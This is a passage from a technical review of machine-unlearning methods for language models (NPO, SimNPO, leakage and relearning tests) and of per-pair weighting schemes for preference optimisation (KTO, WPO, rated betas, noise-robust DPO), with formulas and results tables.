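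Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, compared several methods on the 5 per cent task, averaging the results over five runs. The last column measures how much of the correct wording the model reproduced when asked about authors it was supposed to remember. Every method except plain gradient ascent included a loss on the retain set.

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Wording, retained authors |
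|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | below 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent with retention | below 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning on "I don't know" | below 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

Utility understates the damage done by NPO, which lowered it by only 0.05 but halved the score on the retained authors. The same score barely changed for real authors (0.93 to 0.91) and general facts (0.91 to 0.90), so NPO mainly harmed performance on the material most similar to the forget set.

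The forget-quality test found no clear difference from the retrained model for either SimNPO or NPO, so SimNPO's p-value of 0.99 does not mean that it forgot 25 per cent more than NPO. Zhang and colleagues plotted each method at the epoch with its best forget quality, but a developer can't identify that epoch without a retrained model.

### SimNPO and texts of different lengths

SimNPO, the method that Fan and colleagues propose, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, |y|:

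L = −(2/β) log σ(−(β/|y|) log π(y|x))

If p is the geometric mean of the text's token probabilities, the factor multiplying ∇ log π(y|x) is

W = (1/|y|) × 2p^β / (1 + p^β)

At the start of training, NPO gives every text a weight of 1, however well the model has memorised it. With SimNPO and a beta of 2.5, the weight before dividing by the text's length, |y|, is 0.99 for a text with an average token probability of 0.99, 0.30 at 0.5 and 0.006 at 0.1. SimNPO's weight therefore depends on how likely the text is now, as in the method for removing stock phrases, rather than on how far its probability has fallen.

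The distinction matters when the model has memorised some texts more strongly than others. Suppose two 20-token texts started with average token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.4, and both have fallen to 0.3. With a beta of 0.1, NPO gives the first a weight of 0.17 and the second 0.72, although the two texts are now equally likely. SimNPO gives them the same weight.

Fan and colleagues trained the original model on only half of the forget set, then applied unlearning to both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had not been trained on but 0.00 on the memorised half. SimNPO's forget quality was 0.70 on both halves, and its utility was 0.57, compared with 0.49 for NPO.

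Part of the benefit comes from dividing by length. With a beta of zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each text's gradient divided by its length, and even this version forgot much better than ordinary gradient ascent with a retention loss. In an independent comparison of eight methods in *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) also ranked SimNPO first, though they warn that the ranking procedure has limitations.

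### Choosing the weight on the retention loss

The total loss in these experiments is

L = L_forget + λL_retain

L_retain is usually the ordinary loss for predicting the retained texts, and λ sets its weight. Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 5 on the 10 per cent task. Utility rose throughout, as expected. Forget quality also rose until λ reached 2 and then fell, so an intermediate weight gave better forgetting than no retention loss.

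This can happen because the goal is to resemble a retrained model, which still writes fluent answers about the removed authors but gets the facts wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retention loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts. At a high λ, NPO's share of the gradient may be too small to remove them.

The best value of λ depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues used 5 to remove half of the authors and 12 to remove 90 per cent. For the 5 per cent task, Fan and colleagues searched from 0.5 to 1.5 for NPO but from 0.05 to 0.25 for SimNPO. These ranges are not directly comparable because SimNPO divides the forgetting gradient by the text's length, so a smaller λ can give the same balance.

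Later papers mostly choose λ by trial and error. According to *Forget What Comes Next* (2026), the original TOFU benchmark fixes the retention weight at 1, while the OpenUnlearning software tunes it. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tries retention weights of 1, 2 and 5 for NPO, together with four values of beta, and selects the model with the best harmonic mean of its memorisation and utility scores. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) instead varies the weight on the forgetting loss between 0.2, 0.5 and 1. Its ordinary tuning procedure requires seven training runs on TOFU, and its least compute-intensive alternative requires two.

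Another option is to set an acceptable retention loss, ε, and adjust λ during training. *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025) uses the update

λ ← max[0, λ + η(L_retain − ε)]

where η is a step size. If the limit is 1.0, η is 0.1 and the current retention loss is 1.5, λ rises by 0.05. It falls once the loss drops below the limit. *BLADE* (2026) lowers λ much more slowly than it raises it, because equal rates can make training alternate between forgetting and repairing the damage. It sets the limit from the model's own average retention loss. A developer still has to decide how much loss to accept, but that is easier to interpret than a value of λ.

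### Testing whether the content is gone

Most benchmarks use greedy decoding, in which the model produces its most likely next token at each step. A memorised answer can disappear from this output and still be the model's second most likely answer. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) instead sampled many answers to each question and recorded the most revealing one. If each sample has a 2 per cent chance of containing the fact, at least one of 64 samples will contain it 73 per cent of the time. On three benchmarks, leakage rose sharply with the number of samples for almost all the methods they tested.

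One example shows why the test needs a control. When asked which number would replace bus route 666 to Hel in Poland, an NPO model gave an irrelevant answer under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 samples contained the correct number, 669. One of the samples from a model retrained without the article also contained it. A single correct answer in 64 attempts may therefore be a guess, so the useful measure is how much more often the unlearned model answers correctly than the retrained one.

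*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) asked an unlearned model for an invented author's name and began the model's reply with "The full name of the fictitious author … is". Leakage reached about 0.9, much higher than with the question alone. In this experiment, training had mainly suppressed the form of the answer and left the fact intact, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues had suggested. Fan and colleagues likewise found that, on a benchmark of news articles, NPO cut a score for verbatim recall from 58.3 to 2.5 but reduced a score for questions about the articles' content only from 62.9 to 56.9.

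Changing the model's activations can also restore forgotten content. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) estimated an activation adjustment from English questions outside the evaluated forget set. The adjustment recovered part of the forgotten material in English and in other languages, particularly Chinese.

Further training is a harsher test of whether content has been removed. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) reports that retraining on some of the forgotten facts can restore others, and attributes this to neurons that learn to mask knowledge rather than remove it. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that even unrelated training could reverse the erasure in small, interpretable networks. When Fan and colleagues retrained their models on a fifth of the forget set, forget quality declined more slowly for SimNPO than for NPO.

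Some evidence suggests that the knowledge is erased rather than merely hidden. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classifies NPO as erasure because prompts, passwords and triggers do not bring the knowledge back. A separate readout of what the model knows also fell to the level for unknown items. This definition of erasure rules out only recovery without retraining, and the paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning can restore some knowledge. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) tested a short adaptation procedure on two small NPO models and recovered almost nothing extra. For the more strongly treated model, however, recovery was 32.0 per cent both with and without the adaptation, so much of the content was already accessible.

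*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, places most gradient-based methods at its weakest level of unlearning, where the model stops producing the content under normal prompts but may still contain it. It seems safest to assume the same of NPO. A stricter test would compare how quickly an unlearned model and a retrained one learn the content again, since both will learn it eventually. Dorna and colleagues made such a comparison and found that many unlearned models learned the content faster than the retrained one.

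### KTO and its two class weights

Often a developer has isolated responses that users marked as good or bad, rather than pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such data:

Good response: L = λ_D[1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

Bad response: L = λ_U[1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

λ_D and λ_U are loss weights for the desirable and undesirable classes. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the reference model. KTO calculates it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch, and no gradient passes through it. Raising the probability of all responses together therefore also raises z₀ and gains little.

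KTO's built-in weight differs from DPO's. Its gradient contains the factor σ(s)σ(−s), where s is β(r − z₀). This factor is 0.25 when s is 0 but only 0.045 when s is 3 or −3. DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, whereas KTO gives little weight to responses that are far on the wrong side of the reference point. This reduces the effect of wrong labels but may also leave difficult examples unlearnt.

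If there are n_D good responses and n_U bad ones, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

1 ≤ λ_D n_D / (λ_U n_U) ≤ 1.5

With 1,000 good and 10,000 bad responses and a λ_U of 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. One test of an imbalance this size discarded 90 per cent of the good responses and set λ_D to 13.33. A seven-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way still outperformed one trained with DPO.

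The range came from experiments. The best ratio was 4:3 on a mixture of three datasets and 1:1 on UltraFeedback. The next table gives the results of a sweep on UltraFeedback with equal numbers of good and bad responses, one epoch of training and a λ_U of 1.

| λ_D | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Coding (HumanEval) | Difficult reasoning (BBH) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
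| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Equal weights were best on three of the four tests, but none of the tests measures suppression. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a suppression task, such as preventing toxic output, may work better with more total weight on the bad responses. This could weaken reasoning, since halving λ_D in the sweep lowered the reasoning score by 22 points.

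### Comparison with paired DPO

Developers can build unlearning pairs with "I don't know" as the chosen response. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports results for this form of DPO and for NPO, both with a retention loss. The figures below come from a small TOFU task. "Correct answers" is the share of answers that imply the true answer, and "answer probability" is the geometric mean of the true answer's token probabilities.

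| Measure | NPO | Paired DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, forget set | 30.0% | 12.5% |
| Answer probability, forget set | 10.3% | 84.0% |
| Correct answers, retain set | 34.0% | 94.7% |
| Answer probability, retain set | 83.8% | 96.6% |

Paired DPO suppressed the answers better and did far less damage, yet the memorised text remained highly probable. This could happen if DPO mainly changes how an answer begins. Suppose every token of a 20-token answer starts with a probability of 99 per cent, and training lowers only the first to 3 per cent. The model will rarely begin the answer, but the geometric mean of the token probabilities is still 83 per cent, and anyone who supplies the first token will probably get the rest.

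Changing the beginning of a response may be enough to stop an unwanted habit, such as mentioning imaginary scans, but it is not enough for a private address or hazardous instructions, which someone may try to extract. Paired DPO can also overgeneralise. Zhang and colleagues' DPO models answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions. Neither DPO nor KTO reached a forget quality of 0.05 on the 5 and 10 per cent tasks.

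NPO's results do not transfer directly to paired DPO. In paired DPO, the chosen response's gradient raises the probability of that response, and it also cancels the rejected response's gradient on any opening words the two share. NPO has no chosen response, so it lowers the probability of ordinary words along with the private facts, and the retention loss has to undo this using different prompts. A λ that works well for NPO is therefore a poor guide to how strongly to weight the rejected side of a pair.

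KTO's class weights are closer to that kind of scaling, but KTO computes a separate loss for each response. A good response can therefore affect a bad one's built-in weight only through z₀ and the parameters they share. In DPO, by contrast, a large rise in the chosen response's probability can make the pair's loss so small that training stops pushing down the rejected response's probability.

Success is also measured differently. With invented scans or stock phrases, having fewer is usually better, but unlearning can go too far. The retrained model scored 20.8 for verbatim recall of the news articles, while NPO scored 2.5. A score so far below the retrained model's could reveal which texts the developer had tried to remove.

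## Instruction following: weights from judged severity and from the model's own probabilities

General instruction data contains many kinds of faults, from false claims to clumsy wording. Researchers who weight such data usually report a single score, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. Win rates in this section are corrected for length unless labelled raw.

A win rate does not measure how well a particular fault has been suppressed. Suppose a model invents a source in 5 per cent of its answers, loses every comparison on those answers, and wins 40 per cent of the rest. Its win rate is 38 per cent. Removing every invented source would raise it to about 40 per cent, a gain that chance variation between training runs could hide. The model could also gain ten points by writing more clearly while inventing as many sources as before. Results on AlpacaEval 2 are therefore evidence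 about which weights produce a better general assistant, but only indirect evidence about which weights suppress a given fault.

### Rating each pair's fault

He and colleagues had three language models (Qwen-Max, GPT-5-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash) rate 59,960 pairs from UltraFeedback. For each pair, the rater named the main difference between the responses: safety, factual accuracy, instruction following, reasoning, helpfulness or style. If several applied, it chose the one that comes first in that list. It then gave two numbers from 0 to 1, one for the size of the difference and one for its confidence that the difference is real and the label correct. Each rater repeated this with three differently worded sets of instructions, which makes about 540,000 ratings in total. The formula for a pair's beta is

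βᵢ = 0.03 + 0.27 × size × confidence

In one pair, a user asks where to find a turkey vulture to ride. The chosen response advises against it, while the rejected one suggests that some parks allow it. With one set of instructions, Qwen-Max rated the size of this difference at 0.9, with a confidence of 0.95. The product, 0.855, converts to a beta of 0.26. The default method takes each rater's median product over the three sets of instructions, converts it to a beta, and averages the three raters' betas. This gives the vulture pair a beta of 0.257. A pair whose responses are two rewordings of a sentence about a job candidate gets only 0.067.

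The formula does not account for the kind of fault. In one pair, the rejected response reverses the answer to a school question about acidity. This mistake is harmless but obvious, and the pair's beta is 0.294, higher than the vulture pair's. The ratings therefore measure how clear-cut a difference is more than how much harm it could do. He and colleagues suggest allowing higher betas for safety and factual accuracy than for style, but did not test this.

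### Results on four models

He and colleagues trained four models for one epoch each. They compared the rated betas with ordinary DPO at betas of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and with betas drawn at random between 0.03 and 0.3. The table shows win rates as percentages.

| Model | Before DPO | Random betas | Rated betas, default | Rated betas, best version | Best single beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.81 | 6.02 | 6.82 | 7.55 | 7.45 |
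| Gemma-3-4B | 38.96 | 39.35 | 41.02 | 42.15 | 41.08 |
| Mistral-7B | 13.68 | – | – | 31.23 | 32.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.65 | 32.02 | 34.19 | 34.19 | 34.80 |

The reported improvements on Qwen and Gemma depend on picking the best version. He and colleagues tried 13 versions (combinations of raters and instructions) on Qwen and 16 on Gemma, compared with three single betas, and selected the winners by their scores on AlpacaEval 2 itself. The 16 versions on Gemma averaged 41.08, the same score as the best single beta. A developer who wanted to avoid a search would use the default version, but it scored below the best single beta on all three models with a reported result for it. It scored higher than the common choice of beta, 0.1, on Gemma and lower on Qwen and Llama.

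On the other two models, most versions with rated betas scored below the worst single beta (14 of 16 with Llama and eight of nine with Mistral). The wording of the rating instructions also mattered a lot. With Gemini as the only rater, Mistral scored 20.98 after training with one wording and 31.23 with another.

The default version beat random betas by 0.8 points on Qwen, 1.7 on Gemma and 2.2 on Llama, so the ratings may carry some useful information. But the two sets of betas also differ in how many high and low values they contain, and the random betas were drawn only once. Shuffling the rated betas among the pairs would keep the same values and show whether it matters which pair gets which beta.

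### Whether a larger beta gives serious faults priority

He and colleagues want clear, serious faults to shape the model more than matters of taste. But a larger beta gives a pair more weight in the gradient only early in training. At the start, the vulture pair has 3.8 times the weight of the job-candidate pair. Once D, the difference between the chosen and rejected log-ratios, has passed about 9 for both, the job-candidate pair has more weight.

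The model sees each pair only once in a single epoch, so the stronger initial push probably matters more here. But D can already be large when the model first sees a pair, because it has trained on similar pairs. He and colleagues kept the category labels, so recording D separately for safety and style pairs would show which effect dominates.

A more direct test would turn the same ratings into loss weights. The loss would then push 3.8 times as hard on the vulture pair as on the other pair when both had the same D. The published list of runs includes neither this comparison nor one that gives serious faults the smaller betas.

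Other evidence supports varying beta but doesn't settle whether to raise or lower it for serious faults. *β-DPO* reports that the best beta depends on how informative the pairs are, and adjusts it for each batch. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) reports that this raised the win rate over ordinary DPO by 1.4 points with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 points with Mistral-7B.

### Weighting pairs by the model's own probabilities

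A model may learn little from a pair, even a clear-cut one, if neither response resembles anything it would write. Most responses in UltraFeedback come from models other than the one being trained. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gave larger loss weights to pairs that the current model could have produced itself.

Their argument starts from an imaginary procedure. Sample two responses from the current model, and keep them only if the dataset contains that pair. Each pair would then turn up with a frequency proportional to the product of its two responses' probabilities. Weighting the existing pairs by the same product should have the same effect without any sampling. The loss for one pair is

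L = −w(y⁺) w(y⁻) log σ(m)

The probability of a whole response is tiny and varies enormously, so Zhou and colleagues use an average over its tokens:

w(y) = exp[(1/|y|) Σₜ log(pₜ / cₜ)], where cₜ = Σᵥ pₜ(v)²

Here |y| is the number of tokens, pₜ is the probability of the token at position t, and pₜ(v) is the probability of each possible token v at that position. The correction cₜ is the average probability of a token sampled from the model. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then cₜ is 0.38, and the second token counts as 0.3/0.38 ≈ 0.79 instead of 0.3. Without this correction, the model's own answers to open-ended questions would get low weights just because many different words would fit.

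Averaging over tokens makes the weight fall much less than the imaginary procedure implies. Take a response of 100 tokens in which 90 have a corrected probability of 1 and ten have 0.01. Those ten make the response 10²⁰ times less likely, but its weight is still 0.63. One sentence that the model would never write therefore lowers the weight of an otherwise ordinary response only modestly.

### Why the weight stays constant in the gradient

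The program recalculates the weights as the model changes, but treats them as constants when it computes the gradient. Otherwise training could reduce the loss by making both responses less likely, which would shrink the weights without teaching the model to prefer either response.

This effect would be large at the beta of 0.01 that Zhou and colleagues used. At the start of training, the DPO loss pushes the chosen response's log-probability up with a strength of βσ(−m), or 0.005. Differentiating an uncorrected weight as well would add a downward push of 0.69 divided by the response's length, which is 0.0069 for 100 tokens. Training would then start by lowering the probability of any chosen response shorter than about 139 tokens. Constant weights also match the imaginary procedure, in which the weight only represents how often a pair appears.

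### Gains over ordinary DPO

Zhou and colleagues trained each model five times with different random seeds. The table gives average win rates in per cent, with standard deviations in brackets. "Mixed" data combines the model's own responses with responses from GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model and data | Before | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, other models' responses | 9.5 | 20.6 (0.7) | 24.4 (1.4) |
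| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, other models' responses | 26.0 | 28.2 (0.5) | 33.8 (1.3) |
| Mistral-7B, mixed | 9.5 | 37.9 (1.2) | 42.0 (1.7) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, mixed | 26.0 | 44.2 (1.2) | 45.8 (1.3) |

The first three gains are more than four times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The last is about twice its standard error and less certain. Given the standard deviations, the severity gains of 0.1 and 1.1 points, which come from single runs, could easily be due to chance.

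Changing the data helped more than changing the weights. For Mistral, switching from other models' responses to mixed data raised ordinary DPO's score by 17 points, while WPO added about 4 points with either dataset. The mixed data also had new preference labels from GPT-4 Turbo, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the responses' source.

The correction for uncertainty accounts for much of WPO's benefit. When Mistral was trained on other models' responses, DPO scored 20.6, WPO with uncorrected weights scored 22.0, and WPO with corrected weights scored 24.4. The same weights also improved KTO, which learns from single responses, from 14.9 to 21.1.

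*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) objects to the theory behind WPO's weights. A proper correction for data from another model would divide the current model's probability of a response by its probability under the model that wrote it. WPO leaves out this division, so responses that the other model often writes remain over-represented. The paper therefore describes WPO's weight as a reasonable heuristic, though WPO consistently beat DPO in the same paper's experiments.

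### Penalising outputs the model would never produce

Zhou and colleagues also tested weights based on only one of the two responses. Weighting by the chosen response's probability did worse than the full method in every setting and worse than ordinary DPO in most. Weighting by the rejected response's probability generally did about as well as the full method, so the benefit came from penalising responses that the model was likely to write.

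To see why, suppose the egg assistant starts 60 per cent of its answers with "As", leading to "As I told you yesterday", and 39 per cent with "Boil". The remaining 1 per cent start with "Per", leading to "Per our last conversation", another model's version of the same fault. A DPO step raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's by the same amount. The table shows the effect of moving each by 1 when "Boil" is the chosen token.

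| Rejected token | "As" | "Boil" | "Per" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% |
| "As" | 17% | 82% | 0.8% |
| "Per" | 36% | 64% | 0.2% |
| None, with only "Boil" raised | 36% | 63% | 0.6% |

Rejecting "Per" suppresses the assistant's real habit no better than rejecting no token. The fall from 60 to 36 per cent comes entirely from raising the probability of "Boil". In a real model the two phrases share parameters, so training against one may also make the other less likely, but that effect is indirect and uncertain.

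This argument is weaker for rare faults. If a model gives dangerous advice in one answer out of 10,000, weights based on its own probabilities will favour its more common mistakes, even though the dangerous advice may matter far more. Multiplying the rejected response's weight by a rating of its harm would favour harmful faults that the model actually commits, but neither research group tested that combination.

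### WPO in speech synthesis

A speech-synthesis experiment shows that the choice of beta can matter far more than these weights. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* compared WPO with DPO on the text-to-speech model CosyVoice. The chosen responses were human recordings and the rejected ones were the model's own output. The table gives the word error rate, the percentage of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, on two test sets.

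| Training | LibriTTS | SEED |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, beta 0.1 | 4.59 | 6.33 |
| WPO, beta 0.1 | 4.81 | 6.58 |
| DPO, beta 0.01 | 29.78 | 63.02 |
| WPO, beta 0.01 | 25.57 | 49.08 |

Before training, the error rate on LibriTTS was 3.87 per cent, so both methods made the speech less intelligible at both betas. At a beta of 0.01, which worked well with text, WPO reduced the damage slightly, but the model was still badly impaired. Two other losses, which treat the chosen and rejected responses separately, kept the error rate between 3.67 and 3.77 per cent at both betas.

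WPO did not prevent likelihood displacement either. At a beta of 0.1, the average log-probability per token of the human recordings fell by 0.348 with DPO and 0.295 with WPO. None of the test recordings became more likely with either method.

This was an unfavourable test for WPO. The model had produced all the rejected responses itself, so their weights should all have started near 1. Differences in weight between pairs therefore came mostly from the chosen responses, and weighting by the chosen response alone had done worse than DPO in most of the text experiments. The results also cover only one model, one source of recordings and two values of beta.

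### Combining quality with difficulty

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uni-DPO*, multiplied a weight for the quality of a pair by a weight for its difficulty:

w_quality = σ(η[s⁺ − s⁻])

w_difficulty = [1 − σ(a − τ)]^γ

The scores s⁺ and s⁻ come from an outside judge, and η sets their scale. The quantity a is β times the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, each divided by the length of its response. The target τ is the same for every pair. The parameter γ, which was 3 in the experiments, sets how sharply the weight falls as a pair approaches and passes the target.

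The difficulty weight has much more influence than the quality weight. If the chosen response always scores at least as high as the rejected one, the quality weight lies between 0.5 and 1. It can therefore at most halve the influence of an ambiguous pair, although Peng and colleagues suggest that it filters such pairs out. The difficulty weight falls from 0.73 when a is 2.2 below the target to 0.125 at the target and 0.001 when a is 2.2 above it.

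The table shows win rates in per cent for two versions of Llama-3-8B, with parts of the method removed.

| Training | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 15.5 | 43.7 |
| Full method | 23.8 | 47.2 |
| Without the quality weight | 19.7 | 44.7 |
| Without the difficulty weight | 22.1 | 44.2 |
| Without dividing by length | 5.2 | 47.0 |

Both weights helped, but on the base model, dividing by length mattered far more than either. Without that division, the model scored slightly lower than before preference training. The full method's 8.3-point lead over DPO on that model is therefore not due to the weights alone.

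Difficulty weights emphasise pairs that the model has not learnt, which may include pairs with the wrong label. Pre-DPO, Pan and colleagues' method, which uses an already trained model as the reference, has nearly the opposite effect at the start of training. If the earlier training gave a pair a D of 10, the new run starts it at −10, which with a beta of 0.1 gives a margin of −1 and a built-in weight of 0.73. A pair that the earlier training moved the wrong way, to a D of −10, starts with a weight of 0.27. Pre-DPO therefore gives more weight to pairs that the earlier run learnt and less to those that conflicted with the rest of the data. The higher benchmark scores that Pan and colleagues reported are further evidence that difficulty alone is not a reliable reason to increase a pair's weight.

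### Pairs with small score gaps

*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes several other methods that give more weight to pairs with large score gaps, or train on them first. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, tested the assumption behind these methods by training Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, grouped by score gap. Ordinary DPO gave worse results as the gap became smaller.

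The chosen responses in those pairs were still useful. Pang and colleagues sorted the pairs from largest gap to smallest, trained with DPO on most of them, and switched to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 pairs with the smallest gaps. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model to write the chosen response without pushing it away from a rejected response that may be almost as good. This gave a higher win rate than discarding the small-gap pairs or continuing with DPO.

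The next table shows the effect of changing the threshold below which a pair goes to fine-tuning. The judge was GPT-4.1, so the scores are not comparable with those in the earlier experiments.

| Training | Win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 14.42% | 36.65% |
| Threshold 1 | 6.48% | 25.47% |
| Threshold 1.5 | 3.80% | 2.61% |

The method worked only when it moved a small share of the pairs to fine-tuning. With a threshold of 1.5, which moved about half of them, the model was barely better than before preference training. At the best threshold, the raw win rate rose by 20 points but the length-corrected rate rose by only 5, so longer answers probably account for much of the raw gain. The Arena-Hard score was 16.6, compared with 20.4 for ordinary DPO.

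## Pairs labelled the wrong way round

Giving more weight to difficult pairs makes sense only if their labels are right. If an annotator clicks the wrong button in the egg example, "As I told you yesterday" becomes part of the chosen response, and training makes the unwanted phrase more likely. *RE-PO* attributes wrong labels to simple errors, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile annotators. According to *ROPO* (2024), many studies have found that 20 to 40 per cent of preferences are wrong or ambiguous.

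At the start of training, each reversed pair cancels the push from one correct pair about the same behaviour. If one pair in five is reversed, only 60 per cent of the push remains. The reversed pairs then gain influence, because DPO gives more weight to pairs whose labels disagree with the model's ranking. If the pairs are otherwise identical, the margin stops growing at ln 4, or about 1.4, where the pushes from the correct and reversed pairs cancel out.

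### One setting for the whole dataset

The simplest corrections treat every label as equally likely to be wrong. Write ε for the share of reversed labels and ℓ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss, −log σ(m), so that ℓ(−m) is the loss with the labels swapped. Conservative DPO and rDPO combine the two losses differently:

Conservative DPO: L = (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)

rDPO: L = [(1 − ε)ℓ(m) − εℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

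*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) presents rDPO, a loss designed so that its average over random label reversals equals the DPO loss on clean labels. Conservative DPO does not have this property. Suppose everyone prefers the same response, but 20 per cent of the labels are reversed. With ε set to 0.2, conservative DPO puts a total weight of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on the correct direction, and the margin stops growing at 0.75, compared with 1.4 for ordinary DPO. Conservative DPO adds artificial noise to the real noise, which may explain why it often does worse than ordinary DPO in the experiments below.

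In rDPO, the unwanted terms cancel only on average over many labels. For a single pair, the loss has no lower limit, and the push towards the given label never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the noise rate. This minimum is one third when ε is 0.2. Chowdhury and colleagues proved, for a simplified model and a known ε, that the error is at most proportional to √(d/n)/(1 − 2ε), with d parameters and n pairs. Matching the bound for clean labels takes about 2.8 times as many pairs at 20 per cent noise and 25 times as many at 40 per cent.

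Dr. DPO does not require a noise rate as input. Its one setting controls how much it reduces the influence of high-loss pairs. At the usual value, it multiplies each pair's gradient by σ(m), relative to the batch average. The next table compares the push towards the given label when ε is 0.2. A negative value means a push away from that label.

| Method | Margin −3 | Margin 0 | Margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
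| Ordinary DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| rDPO | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Dr. DPO, before rescaling | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Reliability weight of 0.8 for every pair | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Conservative DPO and rDPO still give the most weight to pairs where the model's ranking disagrees with the label, which are the pairs most likely to be labelled the wrong way round. With Dr. DPO or the reliability weight, these pairs have little effect on training.

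### Estimating a reliability weight for each pair

RW-DPO, the method of Luo and colleagues, estimates a separate reliability weight q for every pair while it trains the model. Let g = tanh(m/2), which runs from −1 when the model firmly contradicts the label to 1 when it firmly agrees. The probability of the observed label is then

qσ(m) + (1 − q)σ(−m) = ½ + (q − ½)g

In this form, a weight of one half removes a pair because it makes the multiplier of g zero, and a lower weight reverses the pair because it makes the multiplier negative.

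If the weights were free, each would jump to 1 or 0 according to what the model already favoured. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty on u = −ln q:

Penalty = λu − u²/(2a) up to u = aλ, and aλ²/2 beyond that

The penalty is zero when a pair is treated as fully reliable, with a weight of 1. It rises with slope λ as soon as the weight drops below 1, so the weight stays at exactly 1 unless the model contradicts the label strongly enough to outweigh the penalty. The slope shrinks to zero as the weight falls further, so the penalty for completely reversing the label is finite.

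Training alternates between updating the model and updating the weights. For the weights, Luo and colleagues replace the penalty with a straight-line approximation at the current q, whose slope is k = max[0, λ + (ln q)/a]. The new weight is

- 1, if g is zero or positive
- the smaller of 1 and k(1 − g) / [2|g|(1 + k)], if g is negative and k is positive
- 0, if g is negative and k is zero

This step standardises the margins by dividing them by a robust estimate of their standard deviation. Margins grow during training, so without this division the method would flag more and more pairs. A threshold c sets how many standard deviations below zero a margin must fall before the weight drops, and λ = eᶜ − 1. The language-model experiment used c = 0.85, which gives λ = 1.34 and a ≈ 4.

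Take a pair with a standardised margin of −3 and a current weight of 1. Then g is −0.905, k is 1.34, and the new weight is

q = (1.34 × 1.905) / (2 × 0.905 × 2.34) = 0.60

Repeating the update at the same margin gives a weight of 0.58 and then about 0.57, where it settles. Other settings, such as c = 1 and a = 0.7, lead to a reversal, with successive weights of 0.67, 0.56, 0.50, 0.44, 0.37, 0.24 and 0.

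A reliability weight of 0.57 removes most of a pair's influence, rather than just 43 per cent. For example, if the pair's margin before standardising is −0.3, its influence falls from 0.57 in ordinary DPO to 0.07. In the language-model experiment, the settings prevented any weight from settling below 0.54, so RW-DPO reduced the influence of suspect pairs but reversed none of them.

### How much one label can reveal

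Honest people disagree, so a label that contradicts even a perfect model may still be a true record of someone's preference. Luo and colleagues turn this into a limit on detection. Suppose the true margin d is known and the label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed. The lowest possible error rate in telling which is

1 / (1 + exp(|d|))

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a pair is labelled the wrong way round is 27 per cent when the reward margin between the two responses is 1, 5 per cent when it is 3 and 0.7 per cent when it is 5. With only one label per pair, no algorithm can identify reversed pairs with an error rate below this probability. To identify every reversed pair in a dataset of n pairs, the margins must be of the order of ln n, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs.

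Reversed labels are usually a minority, which makes them even harder to identify when the true margin is small. Suppose 20 per cent of labels are reversed and the true margin is 1. Out of 1,000 such pairs, about 215 faithful labels and 146 reversed ones will contradict the true model, so a contradicting label is more likely to be an honest minority opinion than a mistake. At a margin of 3, the numbers are 38 and 191, so most contradicting labels are mistakes. The two are equally likely at a margin of ln 4, or about 1.4.

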